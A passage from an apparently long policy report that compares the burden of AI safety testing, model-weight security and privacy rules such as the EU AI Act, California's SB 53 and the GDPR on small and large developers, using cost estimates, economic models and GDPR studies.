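| Certification and related statements | Over $10,000 | Over $41,000 | About 4 times |

If every organisation faced the same fixed cost, that cost could be no more than $2.7 million, because that is the small organisation's entire one-off bill. This is 13 percent of what the large organisation pays, so at least 87 percent of the large organisation's bill comes from being bigger or more complex.

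The large organisation pays about eight times as much as the small one in total, but this is a smaller share of its revenue if its revenue is more than about eight times as large. With a hypothetical 50 times the revenue, it would pay about a sixth as much per dollar of revenue.

These figures are forecasts, and the eightfold gap partly reflects the department's assumptions. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) assumes that small organisations have simpler computer systems and outsource much of their security. The figures therefore aren't independent evidence that small organisations spend less because their systems are simpler.

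The estimates also leave out the cost of meeting the two lower levels' requirements, because contractors were already supposed to have met them. Yet a 2019 audit by the department's inspector general found that contractors did not do so consistently. An AI lab starting with weak security would have to pay for all three levels. It would also need measures that SL3 requires but CMMC was not designed to provide, such as software that stops researchers from copying weights. But the weights might be stored on a smaller and simpler system than a contractor's files are, which would lower the cost.

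GAO reported that the department had concluded the scheme would have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small organisations. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports that businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, also complain that defence security rules are a significant barrier to winning contracts. Like bankers' estimates of compliance costs, these complaints come from firms with an interest in lighter rules. Mitch and his colleagues warn that overly strict security standards for AI could likewise favour well-resourced companies, and they recommend matching requirements to a developer's risk and capacity.

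### What a small lab can rent

A small lab rarely needs its own data centre. It can rent computing from a cloud provider, which already pays for guards, locks and a security team and spreads the cost over its customers. If a provider spends $10 million a year protecting a site with 100,000 chips, the cost is $100 per chip, or about one cent per chip-hour. A lab that rents 1,000 chips for the year would pay $100,000 of that, while protecting its own site might cost millions. Renting turns a fixed cost into one that grows with use, and at RAND's lower security levels it provides much of the physical protection a lab needs.

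However, the provider can't close several of the most common routes to the weights. A lab's employee can still misuse legitimate access, approve dangerous code or leave a spare copy in a poorly protected folder. The lab still has to train its staff, limit their access, set up the rented systems correctly and watch for misuse. It also has to look out for distillation, in which customers send large numbers of queries and use the answers to build an imitation of the model.

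US defence rules divide responsibility in a similar way. A contractor may keep sensitive data with a cloud provider that meets a federal security standard, but the contractor still has to meet the CMMC requirements itself.

Renting also adds people the lab has to trust, because the provider's employees may have physical access to the machines. Confidential computing can reduce this risk by protecting data while a chip is using it, even from whoever runs the machine. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as a next step, though it was not ready for full-scale use in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that commercial chips still fell short of SL5, partly because their makers do not design them to withstand physical attacks.

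Ordinary rented computing is unlikely to be enough for the highest level of security. Comer and Young (2026) concluded in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefits, and favoured custom buildings with few people on site. A provider could build one and rent out space in it, which would spare a small lab most of the construction cost. The lab would still have to vet its own staff and work under the site's restrictions.

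### Models that the developer will publish

A developer that publishes its weights needs to protect them only until release. After that, anyone can download the model, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies.

The saving depends on whether the developer builds its protection or rents it. Suppose the weights are worth stealing only for the four months before release. On the Pentagon's figures for a small organisation, recurring costs would fall from $490,000 for a full year to about $163,000. The one-off cost of $2.7 million would stay the same, so the first-year total would fall by only about 10 percent. A lab that rents protection by the hour could save closer to two-thirds of its cost.

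The saving shrinks if the lab is always training its next model, because it always has unreleased weights to protect. A theft shortly before a planned free release may cost the developer little money, but it can give the thief the model before the developer has finished testing it for dangerous abilities.

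## How the same safety bill weighs on large and small AI developers

Several published estimates of what safety testing costs AI developers express the cost relative to the size of the largest companies, which makes it look negligible. The relative cost for a smaller developer depends on whether testing costs less for smaller companies.

### An estimate for the largest companies

The writer Scott Alexander estimated the cost of testing in late 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He wanted to know whether laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would slow American companies down. He guessed that METR spent $5 million a year and Apollo Research $15 million, on tests similar to those the laws had in mind. Large companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits, so he raised the total to $25 million. He put the cost of training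 GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, at $25 billion to $75 billion. With the lower figure, the share is

$25 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.1%

People at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for later requirements, such as outside audits and chips that reveal their location. He calculated that if American companies could otherwise train a model ten times as big as China's best, these costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

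Both numbers in the division are uncertain. METR and Apollo test several companies' models, so one company might need less than their combined budgets. But METR's fundraising in 2026 suggests that the $5 million guess for its budget is now too low.

The training cost is even less certain. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for each leading model's training programme in 2026, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Some of the difference may come from what each figure includes. A company can use the same chips for many models, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives separate estimates for building a computing cluster and for one training run on it. Even at a leading company, a $25 million testing bill would be about 6 percent of the cost of a $400 million run.

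Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, reached almost the same percentage as Alexander from much smaller numbers. She favoured mandatory testing and estimated that a high-quality set of pre-release tests would cost $235,000. That was 0.12 percent of the $191 million that Google's Gemini reportedly cost to train, and 0.3 percent of GPT-4's $78 million. Alexander's testing estimate is about 100 times hers, and his training cost is about 130 times Gemini's. The similar percentages may be a coincidence rather than evidence that testing costs grow in step with training costs, because she priced one set of tests and he priced a year's work by two organisations.

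### Friction inside the company

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a post on his blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan objected that a company can't separate safety work from everything else it does. He argued that "coordination friction" slows the whole organisation. For example, he estimated that Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but he thinks it strains the business by far more than that.

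Alexander replied in the comments at Strange Loop Canon that his figure already included this friction. He had multiplied the testing cost by ten because people at the labs told him to allow for complexity and delay, so adding more would count the friction twice. Krishnan accepted 1 to 2 percent as a reasonable estimate of the extra cost, but he saw friction as a limit on how fast a company can move, which could do more damage than a tax of the same size.

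Alexander is right about the double counting. Krishnan also has a point, because the damage from a late release depends on what competitors do in the meantime and has little to do with the cost of training. But neither measured the delay, and the Facebook example doesn't measure it either. Krishnan also grants that the lawyers presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth the slowdown.

Friction may not put small labs at a disadvantage. The cost of a delay depends on how many people and chips it leaves idle, and a lab with 30 employees has fewer teams to coordinate. At the scale Alexander had in mind, 1 percent is $250 million, and a lab whose whole training run costs $100 million could not lose that much to complexity and delay. Most of the 1 percent must therefore shrink with the company, and the part that might be a fixed cost is the $25 million for testing.

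One of Krishnan's readers pointed out that the leading labs already do almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. If so, the law would add little to their costs, while a newcomer that has never run such tests would have to pay for all of them.

### The same bill at a smaller company

The table divides three possible testing bills by four bases. The $25 million bill is Alexander's figure, the $2.5 million bill is for a less capable model assumed to need a tenth as much testing, and the $235,000 bill is Wilson's figure.

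| Base | $25 million bill | $2.5 million bill | $235,000 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion training run | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| $500 million yearly revenue | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| $100 million training run | 25% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| $14 million training run | 179% | 18% | 1.7% |

The full duties under the American state laws begin at $500 million in revenue. A training run at the laws' compute threshold of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). The last row shows roughly what a run at the EU's threshold costs at current chip prices.

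If every company has to pay $25 million for testing, that adds 25 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.1 percent to the cost of a $25 billion run, a 250-fold difference. If the smaller lab's weaker model needs only $2.5 million of testing, the lab pays 2.5 percent, which is still 25 times the larger company's share, but most labs could bear it.

A formula can cover the cases in between. Let T be what a developer spends on training, and suppose that

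testing bill = $25 million × (T ÷ $25 billion)^e

The exponent e measures how steeply the bill rises with training spending. If e is 0, every developer pays the same amount, and if e is 1, every developer pays 0.1 percent of the cost of its training run. For a $100 million run, the bill is 25 percent of the cost when e is 0, 1.6 percent when e is 0.5 and 0.1 percent when e is 1. The $2.5 million bill corresponds to an e of about 0.42.

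No one seems to have measured e. It is probably above 0, since a lab behind the leaders can use easier tests and stop sooner, and below 1, since even a weak model needs a minimum team to test it. It may also differ between labs with the same budget, because training spending doesn't fully determine a model's ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a hugely influential and potentially risky model. A lab like that needs nearly the same tests as the leaders but has less money for them. The burden would therefore be heaviest for the small labs that build the most capable models on a limited budget.

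Friction adds little to these shares. If testing costs a fixed $25 million and friction costs a further 0.9 percent of training spending, the lab with the $100 million run pays 25.9 percent in total. Testing costs more than friction for any developer that spends less than about $2.8 billion on training. If testing costs $2.5 million instead, that threshold falls to about $280 million.

The law doesn't impose all of these costs. The state laws exempt developers below their revenue threshold. The EU's testing requirement can apply to a developer whose training run costs $14 million, but such a model is unlikely to need $25 million of testing. An outside assessment at the lowest level proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cost $300,000 to $600,000, or 2 to 4 percent of the cost of the run.

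A developer that can afford to train a model may not easily afford to test it. *Defending Compute Thresholds* proposes extending the duties to companies that retrain an existing model using more than 15 percent of the computing that originally trained it. It argues that this wouldn't burden small organisations, because such retraining costs over $15 million at the American threshold. But testing that cost $2.5 million would add about 17 percent to the cost of a $15 million retraining run.

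### Official forecasts in the United States

American agencies have mostly forecast compliance costs by counting hours of office work. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined three such forecasts for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. He also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours.

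| Rule | Official hours per company, first year | Chatbots' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| California: risk assessments for personal data | 120 | 90–580 |
| California: notices and opt-outs for automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–730 |
| Federal: quarterly reports on advanced AI models | 333 | 280–1,140 |

The two California rules concern privacy. The federal rule is the closest to an AI safety law, though it was only a proposal. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring reports from companies whose models or computing clusters exceeded a set size. It forecast a total of 5,000 hours a year for between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart divided by 15 to get 333 hours each, but if only five companies had to report, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each. At an assumed $100 an hour, 333 hours would cost about $33,000. The forecast covers answering the bureau's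 survey, not the safety tests themselves.

Several industry groups told the bureau that its estimate of 5,000 hours for all companies together was far too low. Peko Wan, the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. At $100 an hour, that is 5,700 to 8,155 hours per company. These were predictions made before anyone had to follow the rule, and, as with banks, the industry has an interest in high figures.

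Rinehart concluded that the official forecasts are probably too low, although he called all the estimates "heroic". The chatbots' estimates are weak evidence for this, since the chatbots have no records of how long the work takes. Their estimates also differed for the federal rule, where ChatGPT's was below the official one, Grok's was slightly above it and Claude's was more than three times as high. Rinehart cites a GAO review that found some official estimates were much too high and others much too low.

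AEI used the same method for New York's RAISE Act and estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. At $100 an hour, the higher estimate would cost $281,000, less than 0.1 percent of $500 million in revenue. Alexander's figure of $25 million is about 90 times as much, presumably because he was pricing a whole testing programme.

The official forecasts can't be used to test whether compliance has economies of scale, because economies of scale are built into their assumptions. California's economists assigned 120 hours of compliance work to every business, whatever its size, and multiplied by the number of businesses. Rinehart adds that small firms might pay more for the same work if they have to hire consultants. The 120 hours would cost $6,768 for a company using its own staff at the official wage, but $17,760 for one hiring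 consultants at $148 an hour.

### Where the EU's 17 percent comes from

Writers on AI regulation often quote two European figures, an extra 17 percent on the cost of AI and €400,000 for a small company. Both go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the think tank CEPS and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission. The study estimated the cost of complying with the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that assesses students or selects job applicants. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models later, so neither figure covers the evaluations, red-teaming and security that Article 55 requires.

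Renda and colleagues imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks each requirement would involve, estimated how long each task would take, and added the cost of outside services and extra staff.

| Requirement | Yearly cost for one system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
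| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17.2 percent of €170,000. It includes about 30 hours of outside security testing, far less than the weeks that METR's red-teaming exercises took.

The 17 percent figure also applies only to a company that does none of this work already. Once Renda and colleagues allowed for what companies would do anyway, their estimate fell to €18,629, or 11 percent. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts the cost lower still, at up to 4 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI, plus 2 to 5 percent for verification.

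None of these percentages applies to a much larger project. If a system costs €1.7 million to develop and needs the same €29,277 of work, the share is 1.7 percent. Applying 17 percent to a $25 billion training run would give more than $4 billion, 170 times Alexander's testing bill. Readers of the study can easily make this mistake, because it estimates the cost for the whole economy by dividing total AI investment into units of €170,000 and charging the full €29,277 for each, so a €17 million project counts as 100 small ones.

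### Where the €400,000 comes from

The larger figure is the cost of a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, checking and monitoring products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 employees, one product and no such system would spend €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and get the product approved, plus €71,400 a year to maintain the system. The first-year total would be €264,400 to €401,450.

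They also estimated the cost for smaller companies, using the formula

cost = F + V × (employees ÷ 100)

Here F is the fixed cost, between €167,100 and €235,625, and V is the variable cost for a company with 100 employees, between €97,300 and €165,825. The formula gives these results:

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–€252,000 | €17,700–€25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–€319,000 | €4,300–€6,400 |
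| 100 | €264,000–€401,000 | €2,600–€4,000 |

The smallest company pays more than six times as much per employee as the largest. But this gap again follows from an assumption. Renda and colleagues treated half of the set-up costs and all of the annual audit and maintenance costs as fixed. The amounts came mainly from one expert at Philips, who drew on his experience with medical devices. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the study's workshop thought his figures were the most realistic.

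The cost of a quality management system also depends on how many products share it. For a company with a single €170,000 product, the first-year cost is higher than the product's development cost. A company that launched ten products at once would pay roughly €38,000 to €74,000 for each. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that the upfront cost could keep small companies out of the market, and some of their interviewees said they might avoid regulated uses of AI altogether.

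A press release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, brought the €400,000 figure to a wider audience. Mueller wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a typical small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the think tank's figures were "largely overstated".

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) correctly objected that Mueller's total for the economy applied the 17 percent to all AI investment, though the study expected only about 10 percent of systems to count as high-risk. CEPS also suggested that Mueller had got €400,000 by adding the set-up and yearly costs himself, but its own study adds them the same way. Mueller was wrong to call the company typical, because the figure describes one that starts with no quality management system.

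There is disagreement over how many AI developers would have to set up a quality management system from scratch. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff thought it misleading to count the cost of such a system because most AI developers already have one. A medical device maker may have one, but a start-up with its first product probably doesn't.

Later papers repeat the figures with fewer of the conditions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) states that compliance might cost up to €400,000 for "some AI systems and models", and that the Act might add up to 17 percent to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats the €400,000 figure for "some types of AI systems". The word "some" is correct, but readers wouldn't learn that the original estimate was for a 100-person company starting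 from nothing, or that it didn't cover general-purpose models.

The Commission's summary supports the idea of a fixed cost more directly. The Commission expected small and medium-sized companies with high-risk systems to bear "similar costs as large companies", but it opposed exempting them because a small company's software can affect millions of people.

### Compliance compared with computing, talent and data

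Frontier developers spend much more on chips and research staff than on compliance. *Sovereign by necessity?* attributes roughly half to two-thirds of development costs to chips and a quarter to a half to research staff. For a $1 billion model, that means at least $500 million for chips and $250 million for staff, so $25 million for testing is small by comparison.

The cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has also grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, GPT-3 cost $2.1 million to train and GPT-4 cost $41 million. A fixed testing cost of $2.5 million would have more than doubled the cost of GPT-3 but added only 6 percent to that of GPT-4. For companies that keep up with the frontier, fixed compliance costs matter less as training gets more expensive.

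Alexander notes that Mark Zuckerberg has offered as much as $1 billion to hire a single AI researcher, 40 times the cost of testing. Krishnan suspects, from personal impressions, that researchers dislike compliance, which could make hiring harder. One of his readers, also relying on personal impressions, disagreed and said that many strong researchers want to build AI responsibly and have moved to Anthropic.

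Data is harder to compare because much of what a company learns from its own customers has no market price, so it is difficult to estimate how much a new company would need to spend to match it.

Wilson argues that training costs, rather than safety tests, concentrate the market. As evidence, she points to deals in which larger companies in effect absorbed Inflection AI, Adept and Character AI. Those deals came before any of the American state laws took effect, so the laws' compliance costs can't explain them.

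The comparison looks different for a developer that doesn't train a model from scratch. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the cost of frontier training as a barrier for small labs and start-ups, and open models as a partial way around it. If a start-up spent $5 million adapting an open model and had to spend another $2.5 million testing it, compliance would raise its costs by half. Current laws usually exempt such a company because it uses too little computing power, but a law without a computing threshold could make compliance one of its main barriers.

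### What economic models predict

Researchers have also built mathematical models of how safety rules affect AI companies. In two of them, a strict enough rule makes a developer leave the market, but neither compares large developers with small ones.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled one company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Each invests in performance and safety, and they share the revenue. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either or both. Each company's profit is

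profit = its share of the revenue − the cost of its investments

The cost rises with the square of the investment, so in the simplest version, doubling the level of safety quadruples the cost. If a company would lose money at the required level, it opts out, and neither company earns anything.

In this model, a suitable minimum safety standard for both companies can raise both their profits, because each can invest in safety knowing that the other has to do its part. A weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, because the general-purpose developer does less and leaves the specialist to make up the difference.

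Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analysed a market in which one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. The provider can make the AI model safer by collecting more training data, at a constant cost per item. Minimum standards raise safety, but very strict ones may lead the provider to leave the market. The analysis covers everyday errors such as bad advice, but not catastrophic risks.

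Neither model includes a separate cost to the developer for proving that it complies. Tsoy includes a fixed cost for audits, but the regulator pays it, so a standard that the developer already meets costs the developer nothing. In reality, the developer would still have to pay to show that it complies, and that cost alone might make a developer with a small enough profit leave.

Both models do include another kind of fixed cost, since reaching a given level of safety costs the same however much the developer sells. Suppose the required safety data costs $20 million, and each customer brings in $1 million before the provider pays for the data. A provider with 100 customers would make $80 million, and one with 15 would lose $5 million, so a strict standard would drive out the smaller provider first. This example extends Tsoy's model, which has only one provider and treats its customers as identical.

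*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) includes a fixed cost for a new developer, but this is a general cost of entry, not a safety cost. The new developer enters only if it expects to earn more than this cost. The established developer announces its future licence fee first and can set it low enough to make entry unprofitable. When the entry cost is in a middle range, the established developer's best strategy is to keep the new developer out.

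A compliance cost too small to deter a newcomer by itself could therefore still matter if it raised the total cost of entry into that middle range. But the model isn't fitted to real prices or costs, so it doesn't show whether any existing safety law has this effect.

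## What European privacy law did to small technology firms

California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so it is too early to measure whether AI safety laws change how many developers enter or leave the market. The closest evidence from technology companies concerns a privacy law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018.

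The GDPR gives people the right to see, correct and delete the data that organisations hold about them. Firms must keep personal data secure, report serious leaks within 72 hours and have a legal basis, such as the person's consent, for using the data. The law covers any firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of affected firms at more than 20 million.

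The law gives small firms little relief. Firms with fewer than 250 employees don't have to keep certain records, but they lose this exemption if they handle personal data more than occasionally, as most firms with customers do. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but a quarter of the 1,730 published fines that Demirer and colleagues collected were under €2,000.

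### Several ways to favour large firms

Some GDPR costs are mostly fixed, such as working out what data a firm holds, writing privacy notices and employing a data protection officer. Others rise with the amount of data or the number of customers, such as answering people's requests to delete their data.

The law could also favour large firms in ways that have little to do with compliance costs. An app that shows advertisements may earn less if it can no longer use personal data to target them. Users may give consent more readily to a company they know. And a website may drop a small supplier because it trusts a large one to keep it out of legal trouble. Any of these could reduce the number of small firms, so a fall in that number doesn't show that fixed costs were responsible.

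### Apps that left and apps that never launched

The sharpest reported declines were on Google Play, the main app store for Android phones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps there from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps rose to 2.8 million in late 2017, then fell by about 32 percent by the end of 2018. Launches of new apps fell by 47 percent, from roughly 200,000 a quarter to about 100,000.

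The researchers found new apps through Google's lists of similar apps, often months after launch. Apps launched near the end of the study had less time to be found, so a simple count of launches would have shown a decline even if there had been none. To avoid this, they compared only apps found within the same number of quarters after launch.

In their model, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue, r, is greater than the cost of developing it, C. The GDPR raises that cost by some amount K and reduces revenue by some amount L, so a launch is now worthwhile only if

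r > C + K + L

If an app costs $5,000 to develop and is expected to earn $6,000, either $2,000 of compliance work or a $2,000 loss of advertising revenue would stop the launch. A count of the apps that never launched can't distinguish between the two causes.

In a survey of 650 German developers in October 2019, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One developer had removed several small apps because the legal situation was unclear. Among those who relied on advertising, 38 percent reported lower revenue, so compliance costs and lost revenue probably both contributed to the loss of apps.

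Many of the missing apps might have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total, which suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed.

Researchers dispute how much of this decline the GDPR caused. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) points out that Google began removing outdated apps and tightening its reviews in 2017, and that the number of apps in Apple's store did not fall similarly. This is a strong objection to blaming the GDPR for the apps that left, but a weaker one for new apps, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. However, the GDPR applies to developers worldwide, so there was no obvious group of unaffected apps to compare with. Something else that changed at the same time could explain part of the fall, as with new banks after Dodd-Frank.

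Many apps also seem to have ignored the law. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) cites research on apps from 2020 in which about 70 percent sent data to tracking companies as soon as the user first opened them, and fewer than 10 percent asked for the required consent. Developers who ignored the law didn't pay to comply with it, which makes it harder to believe that compliance costs drove out a third of all apps, although fear of a fine may have persuaded some developers to leave.

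The study also counts apps rather than firms, and doesn't compare small developers with large ones. A large company might have dropped a little-used app for the same reasons a single programmer would.

### A one-off cost in company accounts

Company accounts offer better evidence of a fixed cost. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) studied about 277,000 firms outside the EU that held or had applied for patents, using data from 2011 to 2020. For each industry in each country, they calculated the share of output sold to EU consumers. They then tested whether profits and sales changed after 2018 in industries that sold more to the EU.

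Profits fell by 2.1 percent at the technology firms most exposed to the EU, but sales didn't change, which suggests that the main problem wasn't lost customers or less effective advertising. Unusual, non-recurring expenses rose by more than 20 percent. The effect on profits appeared in 2017, as firms prepared for the law, and was no longer detectable from 2019. This looks like a start-up cost, similar to the one that Elliehausen and Lowrey found when banks adapted to a new disclosure law.

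Wage bills rose by about a tenth, but operating expenses, which normally include wages, did not rise. These results are hard to reconcile, though they come from different groups of firms because many firms don't report their wages. Frey and Presidente warn that exposure to EU consumers may reflect something other than the GDPR, and they don't claim to have proved that the law caused profits to fall.

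To compare small and large firms, they added EU firms to the data and counted a firm as small if it was smaller than the average for its country.

| How size was measured | Effect on profits at small and large firms |
|---|---|
| Sales | No difference |
| Employees | About 2 percentage points worse at small firms |
| Total assets | A significant fall at small firms, none detected at large ones |

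Frey and Presidente write in the article's abstract that smaller companies bore the main burden, a stronger claim than these results justify. One of the three measures shows no gap, and they acknowledge that the data contain too few small firms. The estimates also changed a great deal between versions. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), an earlier version, reported an 8 percent fall in profits across all firms and almost double that at small technology companies. In the published article, the effect across all industries is not statistically significant.

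### The cost of keeping data

Demirer and colleagues examined costs that rise with use. They obtained records from a large cloud provider and compared firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States. In the second year after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26 percent less data than the US firms and did 15 percent less computing, relative to the difference between them before the law. (These are differences in logarithms. As ordinary percentages, they are about 23 and 14.)

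To convert this into a cost, the economists treated the GDPR as if it had raised the price of storing data by a fraction λ:

effective price = (1 + λ) × price charged by the cloud provider

The economists used price changes from before the GDPR to estimate how firms change their mix of storage and computing when one of them becomes more expensive. If storage becomes 22 percent more expensive, for example, a typical firm's ratio of computing to storage rises by about 8 percent. They then calculated the price increase that would explain the change in each EU firm's mix, and found an average of 22.4 percent.

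The effect on total costs was much smaller. At software firms, the combined cost of storing and processing data rose by 5.3 percent. Data storage and processing make up about 12 percent of a software firm's costs, so its production costs rose by about 0.6 percent. Production costs rose by 0.16 percent in services and 0.08 percent in manufacturing.

Smaller firms faced a larger increase in the cost of data:

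| Firms grouped by number of employees | Increase in the cost of data |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 29% |
| Second fifth | 27% |
| Middle fifth | 23% |
| Fourth fifth | 19% |
| Largest fifth | 14% |

Fixed costs don't explain this gap, because Demirer and colleagues deliberately left them out. A data protection officer's salary, for example, doesn't affect whether a firm stores one more gigabyte, so it can't be inferred from how much data the firm stores. The table therefore suggests that variable compliance costs can also be higher for small firms, perhaps because larger firms have better systems and staff for the work.

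The resulting disadvantage is small. For a software firm with average spending on data, the difference between the smallest and largest fifths of firms is about 0.4 percent of production costs. But the estimates cover only firms that used the cloud both before and after the law took effect, so they leave out any firm that closed or never opened because of the GDPR. Fixed costs would matter most for those firms.

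### Websites that dropped small suppliers

Websites use outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used during 2018. They visited each site through a connection that made them appear to be in France and noted which other companies' servers the site contacted, according to their working paper, *Privacy & market concentration* (2022).

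| Change since just before the GDPR took effect | After one week | At the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all suppliers | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all suppliers | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising suppliers | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | +25% | +6% |

Concentration rose because websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, especially those owned by Google and Facebook. Three-quarters of the fall in supplier use came within two days of the enforcement deadline. That is probably too fast for compliance costs to have driven many suppliers out of business, although a supplier that stopped serving Europeans because of those costs would also have disappeared from the data.

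Johnson and colleagues concluded that websites' own choices caused the change in concentration, because concentration didn't depend on whether a website asked its visitors for consent. Users' trust in famous names therefore doesn't explain the change. Websites may have thought that large suppliers offered a better service or were less likely to break the law, but the data don't show which.

Most of the change was temporary. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, which may have encouraged websites to go back to using more suppliers. The industry was also growing and had no good comparison group, so the figures for the end of the year are less reliable than those for the first week. Concentration among the companies that track mobile app users changed little between 2017 and 2020, according to *Before and after GDPR*.

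### What carries over to AI safety rules

| How a rule can favour large firms | GDPR study that comes closest to isolating it | Whether AI safety rules could do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or one-off compliance cost | Frey and Presidente | Yes, for developers above the thresholds |
| Higher variable cost at small firms | Demirer and colleagues | Possibly, for example in security |
| Loss of data or advertising revenue | None; Janßen and colleagues can't separate it from compliance costs | Mostly not, since the rules concern testing and security |
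| Users' trust in known names | Johnson and colleagues, who found no sign that it mattered | Not through consent, which the rules don't require |
| Business customers dropping small suppliers | Johnson and colleagues | Yes, even for exempt developers |

The loss of a third of the apps on Google Play is a poor guide to what current AI safety laws will do. The GDPR has almost no size threshold and covers millions of firms, while the frontier AI laws exempt nearly all small developers. Many apps earned very little, so even a modest cost could make their developers give up. A similar cost is unlikely to deter a company that can afford a training run above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Part of the effect on apps came from lost advertising revenue, which safety testing doesn't cause.

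The behaviour of business customers may carry over better to AI. A hospital choosing between two AI models might prefer the one from a large developer that has published a safety framework, because that choice seems easier to defend if something goes wrong. A small lab could then lose the sale even if the law exempts it from having to publish one.

Uncertainty about what a law requires could have a similar effect. The GDPR requires "appropriate" security measures, much as the EU's AI Act requires "adequate" protection of a model. In the German survey, 36 percent of developers said they didn't know enough about the GDPR's details. A small lab just above the EU threshold might have to pay for legal advice on its obligations, or delay a release until it understands them.

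The measured effects of the GDPR can also depend on when a study is done. App launches began to fall before the law took effect, so a study of an AI law could miss part of its effect by comparing only the months just before and after its start date. The GDPR's effects on profits and on most website suppliers faded within about a year, but the reduction in stored data doubled in the second year.

Even a well-timed study of the frontier AI laws may not find much, because the laws cover so few companies. Demirer and colleagues could compare about 16,000 EU firms with a similar number of US firms. A study of frontier developers would include a few dozen at most, so one closure or merger could change the result. The GDPR would be a better guide to an AI law without a compute threshold, which could cover start-ups that adapt open models. Like app developers, these start-ups are numerous and often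 don't know whether a product will earn enough to pay for compliance.

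## Sharing, borrowing and automating compliance work

A fixed compliance cost puts small firms at a disadvantage only if each has to pay it alone. Small AI developers could split the cost with others, rely on tests of another model, or have AI systems do the work. Lawmakers could also exempt them, which is simpler but gives up whatever safety the work would have provided.

### Why outside help has not closed the gap for banks

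Small banks already share some compliance costs. A consultant who has studied a new rule can advise fifty banks on it, and a data-processing supplier can update its software once for all its customers. Yet in the CSBS surveys, the smallest banks attribute a larger share of their consulting and data-processing budgets to compliance than larger community banks do.

One likely reason is that outside help covers only part of the work. Let F be the cost of the work that n firms share equally, and R the cost of what each firm still has to do itself. Each firm then pays

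F/n + R

A bank that hires a consultant still has to supply its records, check the advice and answer its examiners. For an AI example with invented numbers, suppose a set of safety tests costs $1.5 million to build, and running it on one model and interpreting the results costs $300,000. A lab working alone pays $1.8 million. If ten labs share the tests, each pays $450,000, and if 100 share them, each pays $315,000. Sharing among ten labs brings most of the saving, but each lab still has a fixed cost of $300,000 to run the tests and interpret the results.

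### Free tools and public testers
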